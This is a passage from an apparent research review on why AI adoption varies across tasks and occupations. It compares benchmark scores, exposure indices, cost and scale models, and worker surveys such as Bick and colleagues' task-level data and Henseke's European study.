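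The shallow slope may be partly due to the study's design. Each request contained all the information needed, and the models had to answer in at most 700 words. If a task takes 20 hours mainly because someone has to collect figures from five departments, including those figures in the request removes most of the work. Mertens and colleagues acknowledge that their method leaves out tasks that depend on files, software or repeated contact with other people. They suggest that their results differ from METR's because METR's tasks mostly have one right answer and theirs often don't. By contrast, in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) studied agents that had to carry out the steps themselves, and found that success dropped sharply as tasks became more complex, even in software engineering.

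### Ranking models and ranking jobs

Forecasting where AI will be used requires ranking tasks correctly, and these tests rank models better than they rank tasks. *ORQA* (Krishnan, Chang and Nagaraj, 2026) contains 480 questions on professional knowledge, drawn from the documents of regulators, licensing bodies and similar sources. Its ranking of models correlates at 0.90 with GDPval's. But the best models answered 78–80% of the questions for healthcare practitioners correctly and only 36–43% of those for office and administrative staff, whereas Mertens and colleagues found almost equal success in the two groups, at 64.9% and 63.9%. Knowing a profession's rules and producing its documents are different skills, so a forecaster has to decide which one matters for use.

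Mertens and colleagues' success rates also don't closely match the pattern of AI use. They range only from 49.8% for legal tasks to 69.0% for installation and repair, while adoption rates differ many times over. Computing and mathematical tasks are near the bottom at 55.6%, although programmers are among the heaviest users of AI. This is partly because the study kept only tasks that involve some text. For repairers, those tasks are few and short, while the computing tasks took people 20 hours on average. Law fits the capability view better, since it has the lowest success rate and, according to *The Open Source Economic Index*, uses AI less than any other white-collar field.

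### What the benchmarks cover

Wan and colleagues, citing Wang and colleagues, report that 39.7% of benchmarking effort goes to mathematics and coding, compared with 3.5% of American jobs. Wang and colleagues themselves put computing and mathematical work at 7.6% of employment. Benchmarks therefore over-represent this work about elevenfold by the first employment figure, or about fivefold by the second.

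Wang and colleagues had an AI model match the tasks in 43 benchmarks for AI agents to O*NET's occupations and activities. By their count, 88% of management tasks and 70% of legal tasks are digital, but only 1.4% of the benchmark examples are management tasks and 0.3% are legal tasks. The benchmarks concentrate on finding information and working with computers, and largely omit dealing with other people. A high score therefore gives little information about how well AI does the relational work that the third view expects to hold it back.

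They blame convenience, since developers prefer tasks that are easy to describe and easy to check. If developers test AI, and partly train it, on tasks that are easy to check, it will improve fastest on those tasks. Capability scores and verifiability will then predict much the same pattern of use, and a forecaster who finds that scores predict uptake won't know whether capability or verifiability explains it.

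SemiAnalysis, a firm that researches the AI industry, argues in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) that a benchmark should focus on the fields where the best models will matter most. Its GDPx benchmark has 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, cybersecurity and finance, and deliberately omits government and real estate. That is reasonable for tracking the best models. But Kan and colleagues also note that many tasks can't justify the price of Fable 5.2, and for those tasks a higher score would not change whether people use it.

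### Tasks AI could speed up but people do without it

Wan and colleagues also estimated how much time AI could save on each O*NET task. They had a model play a worker who splits the task into steps, says how long each one takes, and works out how much time a chatbot would save. For a restaurant host recording reservations, an existing rubric implies that AI saves 80–100% of the time, but the simulation gives 0–25%, because a chatbot with no connection to the booking system can't change the waiting list. In the simulation, 46.6% of occupations have at least half their tasks where AI could save a quarter or more of the time, compared with 68.7% under the rubric.

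They then compared the estimates with Claude's usage logs. Of 7,159 tasks with estimated savings of at least a quarter, 5,681, or 79.4%, had little or no Claude use. Online merchants, for example, could have AI write their spreadsheet formulas and reconcile their bank statements, but the logs contain little sign of either.

Capability predicts use better than the 79.4% figure makes it seem. Claude use was also noticeable in 539 tasks for which the simulation predicted small savings. If Wan and colleagues rated nearly all of O*NET's roughly 18,800 tasks, about 21% of the tasks with large predicted savings had noticeable use, about four times the rate of roughly 5% among the others.

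The cut-off for noticeable use, 0.0025% of work-related conversations, was also high for rare tasks. If users spread their conversations evenly over all of O*NET's tasks, each task would get only about twice that share. A task that few people do could miss the cut-off even if all of them used Claude for it.

Wan and colleagues identify privacy and proprietary systems as the main obstacles, apart from limits built into a chatbot, such as its lack of a body. These obstacles explain why some tasks had small savings in the simulation, but not the 79.4%, which consists of tasks where the simulated worker saved plenty of time anyway. The obstacles also come from a model's reasoning about imaginary workers, so they are guesses about what stops real ones. To explain the unused savings, Wan and colleagues point to the usual course of new general-purpose technologies, which spread only as firms develop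 the workflows and skills to go with them.

### Scores and use since 2024

The contrast between fast-rising scores and slow adoption depends on which scores one uses. Mertens and colleagues estimate that between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the length of task that the best models could do at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, growing about 47-fold. Over the same period, success on tasks of about an hour and a half rose from roughly 60% to just over 70%. Both figures describe the same progress. Mertens and colleagues prefer the second because, when success barely depends on task length, a small rise in the success rate lets models do much longer tasks at the same rate as before.

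They estimate that success across tasks of all lengths rises by 7.9 to 10 points a year. The share of American workers who use generative AI for their job rose by about 6.8 points a year between August 2024 and May 2026, so use has grown slightly more slowly than success. The two quantities are different, though, because a worker counts as a user after one request, and generative AI still takes up only a small share of work hours.

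Newer models have since replaced nearly all of those behind the results in this comparison.

| Result | Newest models tested |
|---|---|
| GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, first results | Models of 2025 |
| Mertens and colleagues, task length | Models released up to the third quarter of 2025 |
| Wan and colleagues, benchmarks | gpt-oss-120b, DeepSeek-V3.1 |
| Krishnan and colleagues, professional knowledge | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 |
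| OpenAI, computer use | GPT-6 Astra |
| Hong and colleagues, October 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra |
| Hong, November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra |

Only the last row describes current models. The older results probably understate what AI can do now, which makes it harder to attribute the low use of AI on many tasks to limited ability. An advocate of the capability view can say that use lags behind ability. If the lag were the same for every task, scores would still rank tasks correctly by how much AI is used, and use would rise first where models succeed most. But AI is probably at least as able to help with cost estimates as it was in August 2025, and workers who prepare them still use it far less than those who judge feasibility.

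## The view that costs, pay and workplaces decide

Even if AI can produce a construction firm's cost estimates, the firm must pay for the software, find its old project files and check the figures. It also already employs an estimator, who may be fast and not very expensive. Many economists agree that AI must be able to help with a task before anyone uses it, but among the tasks it can help with, they expect people to use it where it pays and where the workplace makes it easy.

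### When a faster machine loses to a worker

Lindenlaub, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Exposure*, build a model on this idea. In its simplest form, AI does a task if

AI's output per hour / AI's cost per hour > worker's output per hour / worker's pay per hour.

Lindenlaub and colleagues argue that AI use follows comparative advantage, which they define as producing more per dollar than the worker. Exposure scores measure something close to absolute advantage, which is producing more per hour than the worker.

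Suppose an online shop needs product descriptions. AI can produce 24 an hour for $60, which covers the subscription and the work of entering product details and checking the results. That is 0.4 descriptions per dollar. The shop could employ any of three hypothetical copywriters.

| Copywriter | Descriptions per hour | Pay per hour | Descriptions per dollar | Who does the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
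| Experienced | 12 | $40 | 0.3 | AI |
| Low-paid junior | 8 | $16 | 0.5 | The junior |
| Exceptionally fast | 20 | $40 | 0.5 | The fast writer |

Suppose a shop employs a junior writer, an experienced writer or a fast writer, and AI works faster than any of them. An exposure score would rate their work identically because it assumes a worker of average skill. But the shop gains from AI only if it employs the experienced writer. The junior writer would keep the work because her pay is low, and the fast writer because she produces so much for her pay.

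High pay alone therefore doesn't predict AI use. If the experienced writer earned twice as much and wrote twice as fast, her output per dollar would stay at 0.3. But the cost of AI matters a great deal. If AI cost more than $80 an hour, the shop would replace none of the three with it, and if AI cost less than $48, the shop would replace all of them, even if what AI can do stayed the same.

The formula describes an employer who chooses between paying a person and paying for AI. A salaried worker with a free chatbot makes a different calculation, because she saves time while her pay stays the same. Demirer and colleagues show that the formula can also fail when AI does several steps in a row, because a single check can then cover all of them.

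### What the 60% means

Lindenlaub and colleagues used a representative survey of German employees, linked to data on the workers and their workplaces. They found only a weak relationship between the AI use that employees reported and well-known exposure scores. They then built their own index by estimating how much workers produce relative to their pay and converting exposure scores into estimates of AI's productivity. They had no direct figures for what AI costs to use on each task, so they inferred the costs from the survey. If few people used AI for a task that it should do well, they assigned that task a high cost in their model.

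Their index accounts for almost 60% of the differences in AI use between occupations, compared with 14% for exposure alone. The two measures differ substantially for about 30% of workers.

The comparison is uneven because the exposure model uses the survey only as a test, while the index takes its costs from the same answers it is then used to explain. In the American figures, estimating costs and judging feasibility have the same exposure score but very different rates of AI use. A model that can choose a cost for each task will reproduce both rates by setting a high cost of using AI for the first task and a low one for the second. It would do this equally well if the real reason were that estimators distrust AI, or that the exposure score was wrong.

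The 60% figure is still meaningful, because the costs are inferred for tasks, not occupations, so the index can't simply copy each occupation's rate of use. If accountants and nurses both write reports, the index uses the same cost for both. The estimates of productivity relative to pay may also add information, but the 60% figure doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from them and how much from the inferred costs.

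Testing the index on data not used to build it would help. Researchers could infer the costs from half the occupations and use them to predict AI use in the other half, or use costs inferred from one year's survey to predict AI use in the next. Lindenlaub and colleagues mention no such test in the abstract announcing the result, so the 60% is best read as a description of how Germans used AI at the time of the survey. A forecaster would still have to show that the same costs apply elsewhere or can be measured directly, for instance by timing how long people spend checking.

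The 14% may also depend on the choice of exposure score. *Who Adopts AI?*, a study of firms, technologies and workers, finds that commonly used scores differ substantially in how well they predict observed adoption. A better score would improve the prediction, but probably not make it perfect.

### Fixed costs and scale

The copywriting example treats the cost of AI as an hourly rate, but a firm may have to spend a lot before it can use AI at all. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don't Tell Us* gives the example of a bank that wants a chatbot to replace its customer service staff. The bank must first train a model further on its private data and arrange computing capacity, whether ten customers use the chatbot or a million.

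Suppose this costs $350,000 over the life of the system, and that each enquiry costs $4 when a person answers it and $0.50 when the chatbot does. The chatbot's full cost per enquiry is

350,000 / N + 0.50,

where N is the number of enquiries. It beats the staff once N exceeds 350,000 / (4 − 0.50), or 100,000. A bank with a million enquiries pays $0.85 for each, while one with 20,000 pays $18 and does better to keep its staff. The task, the model and the pay are the same at both banks. If the fixed cost fell to $35,000, the smaller bank would pay $2.25 and would switch too.

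Lashkari, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Scale*, build this into a theory of automation and apply it to computer vision, AI that interprets images. They estimated the fixed costs from an experiment that measured how much further training a vision model needs to reach a given accuracy. To estimate costs for every vision task in the economy, they had a language model rate how complex each task is and how many errors it can tolerate, according to the March 2026 draft.

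Scale, meaning how much of a task there is to spread the fixed cost over, accounts for about 63% of the differences between tasks in AI's comparative advantage. The earlier draft put the figure at roughly three-quarters, so it depends on the details of the model. It measures differences in the model's calculated advantage, not in reported use, so it isn't comparable with the 60% for Germany. Starting from American data for 2023 and assuming that computing keeps getting cheaper, Lashkari and colleagues project that 23% of firms, employing 60% of workers, will use computer vision for automation by 2035.

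In another study of computer vision, Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI*, 80% of vision tasks were technically feasible to automate. Only 23% of tasks, weighted by pay, were also worth the money to automate once the cost of adapting the technology to each business was included.

These results apply less well to chatbots, because the AI company has already paid to train the model and spreads the cost over all its customers. A firm pays almost no fixed cost when an employee describes a project to an ordinary chatbot to judge whether it is feasible. Using AI for cost estimates does have a fixed cost if the firm must first give it access to internal data. A firm can recover that cost if it prepares thousands of estimates a year, but may not if it prepares twenty. This would explain part of the gap between the two tasks, but checking it would require comparing estimators at large and small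 firms.

Firms can also reduce or avoid fixed costs. MIT FutureTech describes research by Rebekah Dix and others showing that cloud services let firms pay for computing capacity according to how much they use. Flavio Calvino and Luca Fontanelli analysed French survey data in which some firms buy AI and others develop it themselves. Firms that develop it tend to be larger and newer, and they already own more information technology.

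Switching from one AI product to another also seems to take effort or money. Andrey Fradkin and others studied OpenRouter, a platform where users can easily swap one company's model for another's. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 3.7, demand shifted away from Claude Sonnet 3.5 but barely fell for other companies' models. MIT FutureTech suggests that trying out models may take more time or money than it appears to, that users may have built software around a particular model, or that the models may differ in ways that matter to users. Any of these would weaken the link between higher test scores and more use.

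### Large firms

If fixed costs matter, large firms should use AI more, and they do. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which uses the Census Bureau's business survey, reports that 50–60% of very large firms in information, professional services and finance used AI in the three months to January 2026, compared with 18% of all firms. Among firms that use AI, 57% use it in three or fewer business functions. *Who Adopts AI?* similarly links firm size and digital maturity to whether firms adopt AI and how widely they use it.

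But the share of firms using AI would rise with firm size even if size made no difference to anyone's decision. If every worker had a 5% chance of using AI, independently of colleagues, a firm of five would have a 23% chance of containing at least one user, and a firm of 100 would have a 99% chance. Managers don't know about every user, so the real effect is weaker, but it still exaggerates the gap between large and small firms. Figures on individual workers avoid this problem, and in the European survey described below, workplace size matters much less.

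### Why use could jump

In *The Directions of Technical Change*, Koren, Bárány and Wohak (2026) treat AI as something that takes up the worker's own time and attention, because she has to instruct the tool and review its work when she could be working herself. She uses the tool only if an hour of supervising it adds more than an hour of her own work would.

A hypothetical lawyer can write two research memos in an hour, or get three by spending that hour supervising an AI tool. The tool has an absolute advantage in memos, but her job needs few of them, so one more is worth only $50 to her firm, while an hour of her ordinary work is worth $200. An hour of supervising the tool yields $150, so she doesn't use it. If the tool improves to four memos an hour, she only breaks even and a survey would detect no change, but at five she starts using it.

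Koren and colleagues conclude that an absolute advantage is necessary for adoption but not sufficient. In their model, a job combines several tasks, and a tool produces tasks in a fixed mix, such as three summaries for every calculation. They represent the tool's mix as an arrow, and draw a second arrow for the mix of extra work that would help the worker most. The angle between the arrows, θ, measures how badly the tool fits her needs. Their assumptions imply that she uses it if

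cos θ > c₀ / c,

where c is the tool's capability and c₀ is the level at which a perfectly fitting tool first becomes worth using. The cosine is 1 for a perfect fit and falls slowly at first as the angle grows, which makes the early gains very large.

| Capability above the entry level | Widest misfit that is still worth using |
|---|---|
| 1% | 8° |
| 10% | 25° |
| 50% | 48° |
| 100% | 60° |

Once capability is 1% above the entry level, every tool within 8 degrees of the worker's needs is worth using. When capability is already twice the entry level, an increase of the same size adds about a sixth of a degree to that limit. A small improvement can therefore bring many new uses near the entry level but hardly any well above it.

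Between the entry threshold and a higher one, a worker does best to use AI for only part of her work. The entry threshold depends on both her skills and what her job requires, so Koren and colleagues think it makes no sense to ask which workers or which jobs will adopt AI without specifying which worker is in which job. This is a problem for any score that gives one number to a whole occupation.

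The theory has no usage data behind it, and it leaves out employers' rules and any conflict between what workers and firms want. It would be hard to refute with national figures, because sudden changes by individuals add up to a smooth rise if workers' thresholds differ widely, while use could stay flat for a long time and then rise quickly if the thresholds are close together. A survey that follows the same workers through several model releases could show whether individuals change suddenly.

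### Thirty-five European countries

The best evidence on workplaces comes from *From Exposure to Adoption* (Henseke, 2026), which uses interviews with about 36,600 workers in 35 European countries, most of them held in the first half of 2024. The study found that 12% used AI tools such as ChatGPT at work, ranging from under 3% in Bosnia and Herzegovina to about a quarter in Luxembourg. These levels are now out of date, but the study is still useful for comparing people and places that had access to the same technology.

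Henseke measures exposure by applying Eloundou and colleagues' rubric to the tasks that workers report in an international survey of adult skills. AI use rises from 1.5% among the fifth of workers in the least exposed occupations to nearly 25% among the most exposed fifth, so the structure of tasks matters. A rise in exposure of one standard deviation goes with a rise in use of 10.1 percentage points. Controlling for education, seniority and computer use reduces this to 6.6 points, and also controlling for industry, workplace size and employment status reduces it to 4.9. About half of the original link may therefore reflect who holds the exposed jobs and where they work.

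He then tests which features of workers and workplaces strengthen the link between exposure and use. Comparing employees within the same occupation, he estimates how much more AI use differs with each feature when the occupation's exposure is one standard deviation higher. For example, the gap in AI use between employees with and without higher education grows by 2.7 points, with the other features held constant.

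| Feature | Added effect, alone | Added effect, others held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Higher education | 3.8 points | 2.7 points |
| Training in the past year | 4.0 points | 2.7 points, uncertain |
| More problem-solving and learning in the job | 3.1 points | 1.9 points |
| More say in the organisation's decisions | 2.5 points | 1.6 points |
| More control over one's own tasks | 1.7 points | 0.4 points, uncertain |
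| Workplace with over 100 people | 2.4 points | 1.2 points, uncertain |

"Uncertain" marks estimates that chance could explain. For features measured on a scale, such as how much say employees have in decisions, the figures compare employees one standard deviation apart. In the last column, the estimated effect of training is as large as that of education but less precise, so it would be wrong to conclude that training doesn't matter. How repetitive the job is makes no clear difference. Men in exposed jobs use AI more than women in the same occupations, and none of the other features explains this gap.

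The result for employees' say in decisions is the most interesting for this view, because it concerns how the organisation works rather than what the job consists of. Employees score high on this measure if their managers consult them before setting objectives and they can apply their own ideas. Such workplaces may make people more willing to try AI, or give them more freedom to fit it into their work. But good managers may both consult their staff and buy AI tools, and a single round of interviews can't distinguish between these explanations.

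Countries differ in a similar way. Where more people use AI, the link between exposure and use is also stronger, with a correlation of 0.89. Henseke suggests that some conditions let workers in exposed jobs act on their opportunities. That may be right, but the pattern is partly arithmetic. Cleaners and food preparation assistants hardly use AI anywhere, so a country's average can't rise much unless workers in exposed jobs use it more, which makes the link steeper. The same arithmetic applies to the table. If AI use rises by the same proportion in every occupation, it rises by the most percentage points where it is already high.

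The share of workers who use a computer nearly all the time is the best single predictor of how strong the link is in a country (a correlation of 0.88). With computer use held constant, the next best predictors are how many workers receive training (0.49) and how much problem-solving the average job involves (0.41). Economic output per worker adds nothing (0.04), and neither does the share of workers with higher education. Henseke finds the clearest effect of training between countries and of education between individuals. With only 35 countries, he can't test several national features at once.

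### Who pays for the AI

An employer can influence use by buying a subscription. Epoch AI's *Half of employed AI users now use it for work* compared employed Americans who had used AI in the past week. Among those whose employer paid for access, 76% used AI at least as much for work as for personal tasks, compared with 58% of those who paid for themselves and 38% of those on a free plan. Causation could run either way, because employees who already rely on AI at work are more likely to ask for a subscription, and firms are more likely to buy one for staff whose work suits AI.

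In July 2026, Epoch AI compared who pays for AI across occupations. It asked 469 people who had used AI for work in the past week what type of plan they mostly used, and sorted nearly all of them into five occupational groups, such as sales and office workers. The groups contain between 49 and 207 people, so Epoch AI warns that only large differences between them are meaningful. Since every respondent already used AI, the comparison can't show whether a subscription leads people to start using it. To test this, researchers would need employers to give subscriptions to some randomly chosen staff and not to others doing the same work.

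### Organisations and the pace of change

Danish evidence suggests that employers affect how people use AI as well as whether they use it. Humlum and Vestergaard's *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026) finds that most employers in exposed occupations have started chatbot initiatives, and that they adapt to AI by reorganising tasks, including adding new work in generating content. According to Henseke's review of their earlier research, about 8% of chatbot users said AI had given them entirely new tasks, rising to 17% where the employer promoted its use. People who did not use chatbots most often cited a need for training, and employers' restrictions were another leading barrier. Henseke also discusses a comparison of Europe and the United States by Bick and others, in which employers' encouragement explains more of the gap between countries than any other factor.

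Permission and a budget do not always lead to heavy use of AI, however. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. More than two thirds regularly used AI, but their use averaged only 1.5 hours a week. Few people are freer to buy a subscription or ignore a restriction, so something else must limit their use. They may lack time to learn new habits, or much of their work may be meetings and decisions in which AI helps little. The second explanation would mean that the structure of tasks affects how much they use AI.

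Bick and colleagues found that, in most tasks, fewer than half of workers use AI, so differences between employers could matter a lot.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan give the broadest version of this view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they argue that people and organisations will change more slowly, and that this will set the pace of AI's effects. They accept that AI may automate AI research, without assuming that superintelligence will follow. They also see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with checkable results and on open-ended ones, so they partly share the checking view.

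Their argument concerns AI's effects, which can lag behind its use. An employee can start using a chatbot without any reorganisation at work, so organisational change should matter least for occasional help with a text. It should matter most where AI needs a firm's data, has to fit into several people's work, or takes over a whole task. An advocate of the capability view would reply that a good enough agent could do much of the reorganising itself, but the firm would still have to give it access to the files and decide who is responsible for its work.

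## How well exposure scores match what workers report

Each of the five views implies a ranking of tasks, which researchers can compare with what workers report. The most detailed comparison so far uses the Real-Time Population Survey. Bick and colleagues asked Americans about their AI use task by task in August and November 2025 and in February and May 2026. They calculated an adoption rate for each task and occupation, then checked how well six published scores predicted those rates.

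### How the survey works

The survey company Qualtrics invites people online from a panel of about 15 million, pays them roughly $2 each, and discards responses from anyone who finishes in less than half the typical time. Employed respondents type in their job title, and about 40% pick a match from the suggestions that appear. A program offers the others the five occupations that best fit their title and industry. About 4% of workers reject all five, and Bick and colleagues drop them, leaving 13,920 workers across the four waves.

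The other respondents then tick which of their occupation's ten main O*NET activities they perform and which of those they regularly do with generative AI. An occupation's adoption rate counts everyone who uses AI for any part of the job, so it is usually higher than the rates for single tasks. About 16% of occupations have a rate above 70%, but no task does, and fewer than 3% of tasks have a rate above 50%. More than 80% of occupations and more than 40% of tasks have rates above 20%. Bick and colleagues call this pattern "widespread but shallow".

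People who answer online surveys for money are probably more at ease with computers than their colleagues. Bick and colleagues weight the answers to match government figures, including those on age, education, income and occupation, but weighting can't add workers who never go online, so their estimate of use may be a little high. A separate American survey by Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026), *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, found that use at work was in the mid-to-high 30% range at the end of 2025. That is below the 45% that Bick and colleagues found in May 2026, though use may have grown in between.

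Random error limits how well any score can do. Occupations' rates in one wave correlate at about 0.82 with their rates in another, and tasks' rates at about 0.75. If r is this correlation, a standard formula gives the reliability of four pooled waves as

4r / (1 + 3r),

which is 0.95 for occupations and 0.92 for tasks. A perfect predictor of the true rates would have roughly these values of R². The real limits are probably a little lower, because the correlations leave out the rarest occupations and tasks, whose rates are the noisiest.

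### Six scores compared with reported use

All six scores predate the survey. The table shows how much of the difference in reported use each one explains.

| Score | R² across occupations | R² across tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Felten and colleagues' index of abilities (2021) | 0.529 | not tested |
| Broad score (zeta) | 0.496 | 0.439 |
| Middle score (beta) | 0.402 | 0.338 |
| Webb's patent score | 0.228 | not tested |
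| Direct score (alpha) | 0.045 | 0.065 |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues' rubric (2018) | 0.006 | not tested |

Even the best score explains far less of the variation in workers' reports than random error would allow. The 2018 rubric explains almost none of it, which is unsurprising because the rubric covers machine learning before chatbots and gives nearly all occupations similar scores.

The three versions of Eloundou and colleagues' score give zero, half or full credit to tasks that need extra software, and the versions that give more credit match workers' reports better. This is consistent with the text view, because ordinary chatbots can now do some of what needed extra software in 2023, and firms have built other connections themselves. The poor fit of the direct score, which gives no credit, is harder to explain on that view. It counts the tasks that a language model could already speed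 up on its own in 2023, and people should have started using AI for those first.

### Desk work and physical work

The broad score may also do best because it comes closest to separating desk work from physical work. That distinction alone could predict much of the variation in occupations' rates. The distribution published by Bick and colleagues implies that these rates have a standard deviation of about 21 percentage points. If half of all workers had desk jobs, labelling each occupation "desk" or "not desk" would match the broad score's R² of 0.496 if the two groups' average rates were about 29 points apart. A gap of that size is plausible, because the ten occupations with the highest rates, all above 78%, are all desk jobs, and the ten with the lowest, all below 15%, mostly involve manual work or care.

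The order of the scores in the table also supports this. Felten and colleagues' index fits best, and Rai found that it tracks the difference between cognitive and manual work even more closely than GPT-4's ratings do. The direct score gives most desk tasks no credit, while the broad score gives them full credit. When Tomei and Klein Teeselink removed physical tasks, more than a third of the remaining occupations had the highest possible broad score. The broad score, the version that best predicts use, therefore does little to distinguish one desk job from another.

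The split between desk and physical work can't fully explain why exposure scores match reported AI use. Webb's patent score hardly correlates with a job's cognitive demands, yet it explains 23% of the differences in reported use between occupations. In Henseke's European data, about two thirds of the link between exposure and use remains after controlling for education, seniority and computer use. His measure of computer use only separates people who use a computer nearly all the time from everyone else, so it may miss some differences between desk jobs.

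A Korean survey shows the same broad pattern. In *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026), 51.8% of workers reported using generative AI for work, and rates of use were higher in occupations that scored higher on an index built with Felten and colleagues' method. Professionals, managers and office staff used it most, while service, sales and manual workers used it much less. That order is easy to guess without an index, so the result adds little evidence for the scores.

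### The largest misses

To see where the broad score predicts adoption poorly, Bick and colleagues fitted a straight line through the scores and the adoption rates, which gives a predicted rate for each score. They then listed the ten tasks with adoption rates furthest below the line and the ten furthest above it. Eight of these twenty tasks have the same predicted rate, 27.8%.

| Task with a predicted rate of 27.8% | Reported rate |
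|---|---|
| Estimating project or operating costs | 10.7% |
| Helping people get additional services | 12.3% |
| Ordering medical tests or procedures | 14.3% |
| Preparing medical documents | 14.6% |
| Evaluating whether a project is feasible | 49.8% |
| Researching laws and precedents | 50.1% |
| Developing business or marketing plans | 52.1% |
| Developing models of systems or products | 55.5% |

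All eight tasks are mostly desk work, so the split between desk and physical work can't explain why their rates differ by up to a factor of five. The four with high rates produce something the worker will usually think about and revise, such as a plan or a set of precedents. The four with low rates more often lead directly to an action that affects someone else, such as a blood test or a price in a bid. Errors in the low-rate tasks may be more serious and harder to undo. This interpretation comes from the same answers it is meant to explain, so it would need testing on other tasks.

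Other large misses involve whole occupations or tasks with different predictions.

| Occupation or task | Reported rate | Predicted rate |
|---|---|---|
| Receptionists and information clerks | 7.6% | 54.0% |
| Medical secretaries | 16.8% | 61.0% |
| Bank tellers | 18.1% | 51.8% |
| Data entry keyers | 26.7% | 56.1% |
| Checking documents for accuracy or compliance | 7.9% | 27.6% |
| Prescribing treatments or devices | 4.9% | 25.5% |
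| Chief executives | 79.7% | 52.4% |
| Computer and office machine repairers | 75.7% | 36.0% |
| Special education teachers | 70.9% | 38.6% |
| Resolving personnel or operational problems | 40.3% | 16.8% |

Physical presence best explains why receptionists report less AI use than their exposure scores suggest. They score high because much of their work involves language, but they have to answer visitors at the desk and callers on the phone immediately. Typing a visitor's question into a chatbot would slow them down.

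Tellers also deal with people in person, but their low use is harder for the checking view to explain, because it is easy to check whether a teller's cash balances. Data entry keyers are a clearer problem. They turn documents into records, and a second person can check a record against its source in seconds, so the text view and the checking view should both predict heavy use. Ordinary software may have taken over the most checkable clerical work long before chatbots, leaving badly scanned forms and odd cases. Or keyers may be unable to add a tool to their employer's system. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

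How easily the user can check the result explains the difference between document checking and legal research better than text or responsibility does. Both tasks take in and produce text, so both seem to fit the text view, and both have serious consequences. If AI reports that a contract complies with the rules, the only way to confirm this is to read the contract, so somebody who has to answer for the result saves no time. In legal research, a lawyer can confirm a precedent by opening the case. Prescribing has a simpler explanation, since the law reserves it for certain professionals and holds them responsible.

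Machine repairers do physical work, but they also have questions about error codes, wiring and manuals, and they can soon tell whether an answer was right by whether the machine works. Similarly, teachers' pupils need a person, but AI can draft lesson plans, adapted worksheets and letters to parents. Bick and colleagues suggest that jobs like these involve more information-gathering, planning and communication than the exposure scores capture.

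Chief executives' use of AI is the clearest evidence against the idea that relationships and responsibility keep people from using AI for assistance. Few people carry more responsibility, and their decisions are hard to judge right or wrong even years later. Use is also higher than predicted for resolving personnel problems, which mostly involves dealing with other people. Bick and colleagues group all activities into 37 broad types. Among those that involve other people, resolving conflicts and negotiating ranks highest and caring for others ranks lowest, apparently because people use AI to prepare for difficult conversations but not for physical care such as washing a patient.

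Bick and colleagues attribute higher AI use than predicted mainly to autonomy, and lower use mainly to privacy rules, compliance and fixed procedures. They argue that executives and repairers decide how to do their work, while clerks have less freedom and handle confidential records. However, they don't measure autonomy. Henseke does, and he found that control over one's own tasks made little clear difference once he held other features constant, while a say in the organisation's decisions mattered more. Operations research analysts don't fit the explanation either. Their technical desk work seems to leave room for experiment, but only 33.0% use AI, compared with a predicted 61.0%.

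Some of the surprises may also come from chance or from the use of an online panel. An occupation needs only 20 respondents to appear in the comparison, and if the true rate in an occupation with 20 respondents is 40%, about one sample in a hundred will miss it by 27 points or more. The high rates for construction equipment operators (60.7% reported, 19.5% predicted) and laundry workers (49.0% and 20.6%) are especially open to doubt, because people in these trades who answer online surveys may be unusual. This is less of a concern for the low rates among clerks, since an online panel should, if anything, overstate their use of AI.

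### Nearly necessary, but a weak predictor

A task feature can be nearly necessary for AI use and still predict it poorly. Suppose there are 1,000 pairs, each made up of a worker and one of their tasks, such as "Ana, writing reports" or "Ben, painting walls".

| | Uses AI | Doesn't use AI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task starts and ends as text | 180 | 420 | 600 |
| Other task | 4 | 396 | 400 |
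| Total | 184 | 816 | 1,000 |

Of the 184 uses of AI, 180 are for text tasks, so being a text task is nearly necessary for AI use. But 70% of the text pairs involve no AI. If we don't know whether a task is a text task, the best guess for every pair is an 18.4% chance of AI use, and the squared errors add up to 150. If we know, the best guesses are 30% for text tasks and 1% for the others, and the squared errors add up to 130. Knowing whether a task is a text task therefore gives an R² of only 0.13.

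The fit is much better after averaging by task. Suppose the 1,000 pairs come from ten tasks with 100 workers each, and 30 workers use AI in each of the six text tasks, but only one does in each of the other four. Whether a task is a text task then predicts the ten adoption rates perfectly, with an R² of 1. Similarly, the broad score explains 44% of the differences between the adoption rates of tasks, but only 2.8% of the differences between individual pairs of workers and tasks.

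Task structure may therefore matter even if R² is low for individuals, and a high R² for averages doesn't prove that it decides who uses AI. A forecaster can rely on the feature to predict where AI won't be used. In the example, she would be wrong about 1% of the time if she predicted no use for non-text tasks, but 70% of the time if she predicted use for text tasks.

Workers report using AI even for tasks that are not text-based, such as positioning tools or equipment (34.1%) and testing sites or materials for environmental hazards (37.9%), probably because they use it for the planning and reading involved in the physical work.

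### What the task reveals about one worker

Bick and colleagues found that knowing which task a worker is doing explains about 11% of the variation in whether she uses AI for it. No score based on a description of the task, however good, could explain more in this survey. The share of workers who use AI for a task averages about 20%, so the variance of a yes-or-no answer is 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.16. That share differs between tasks with a standard deviation of about 13 points, or a variance of about 0.018, which is 11% of 0.16. The limit will rise only if the shares for individual tasks move closer to 0% or 100%.

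Fewer than 3% of tasks have a rate of regular AI use above 50%, so the best guess for whether a given worker uses AI regularly for a given task is almost always that she doesn't.

Occupation also explains about 11% of the variation in AI use for particular tasks. It explains 17.6% of the variation in whether workers use AI for their jobs at all, compared with 8.1% for the broad score and 8.6% for Felten and colleagues' index.

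A statistical model with an average for each task explains 11% of the variance. Adding an average for each worker raises this to 44%. Replacing the worker averages with education, age, sex and race gives 13%, so workers who are similar on these measures still differ a great deal.

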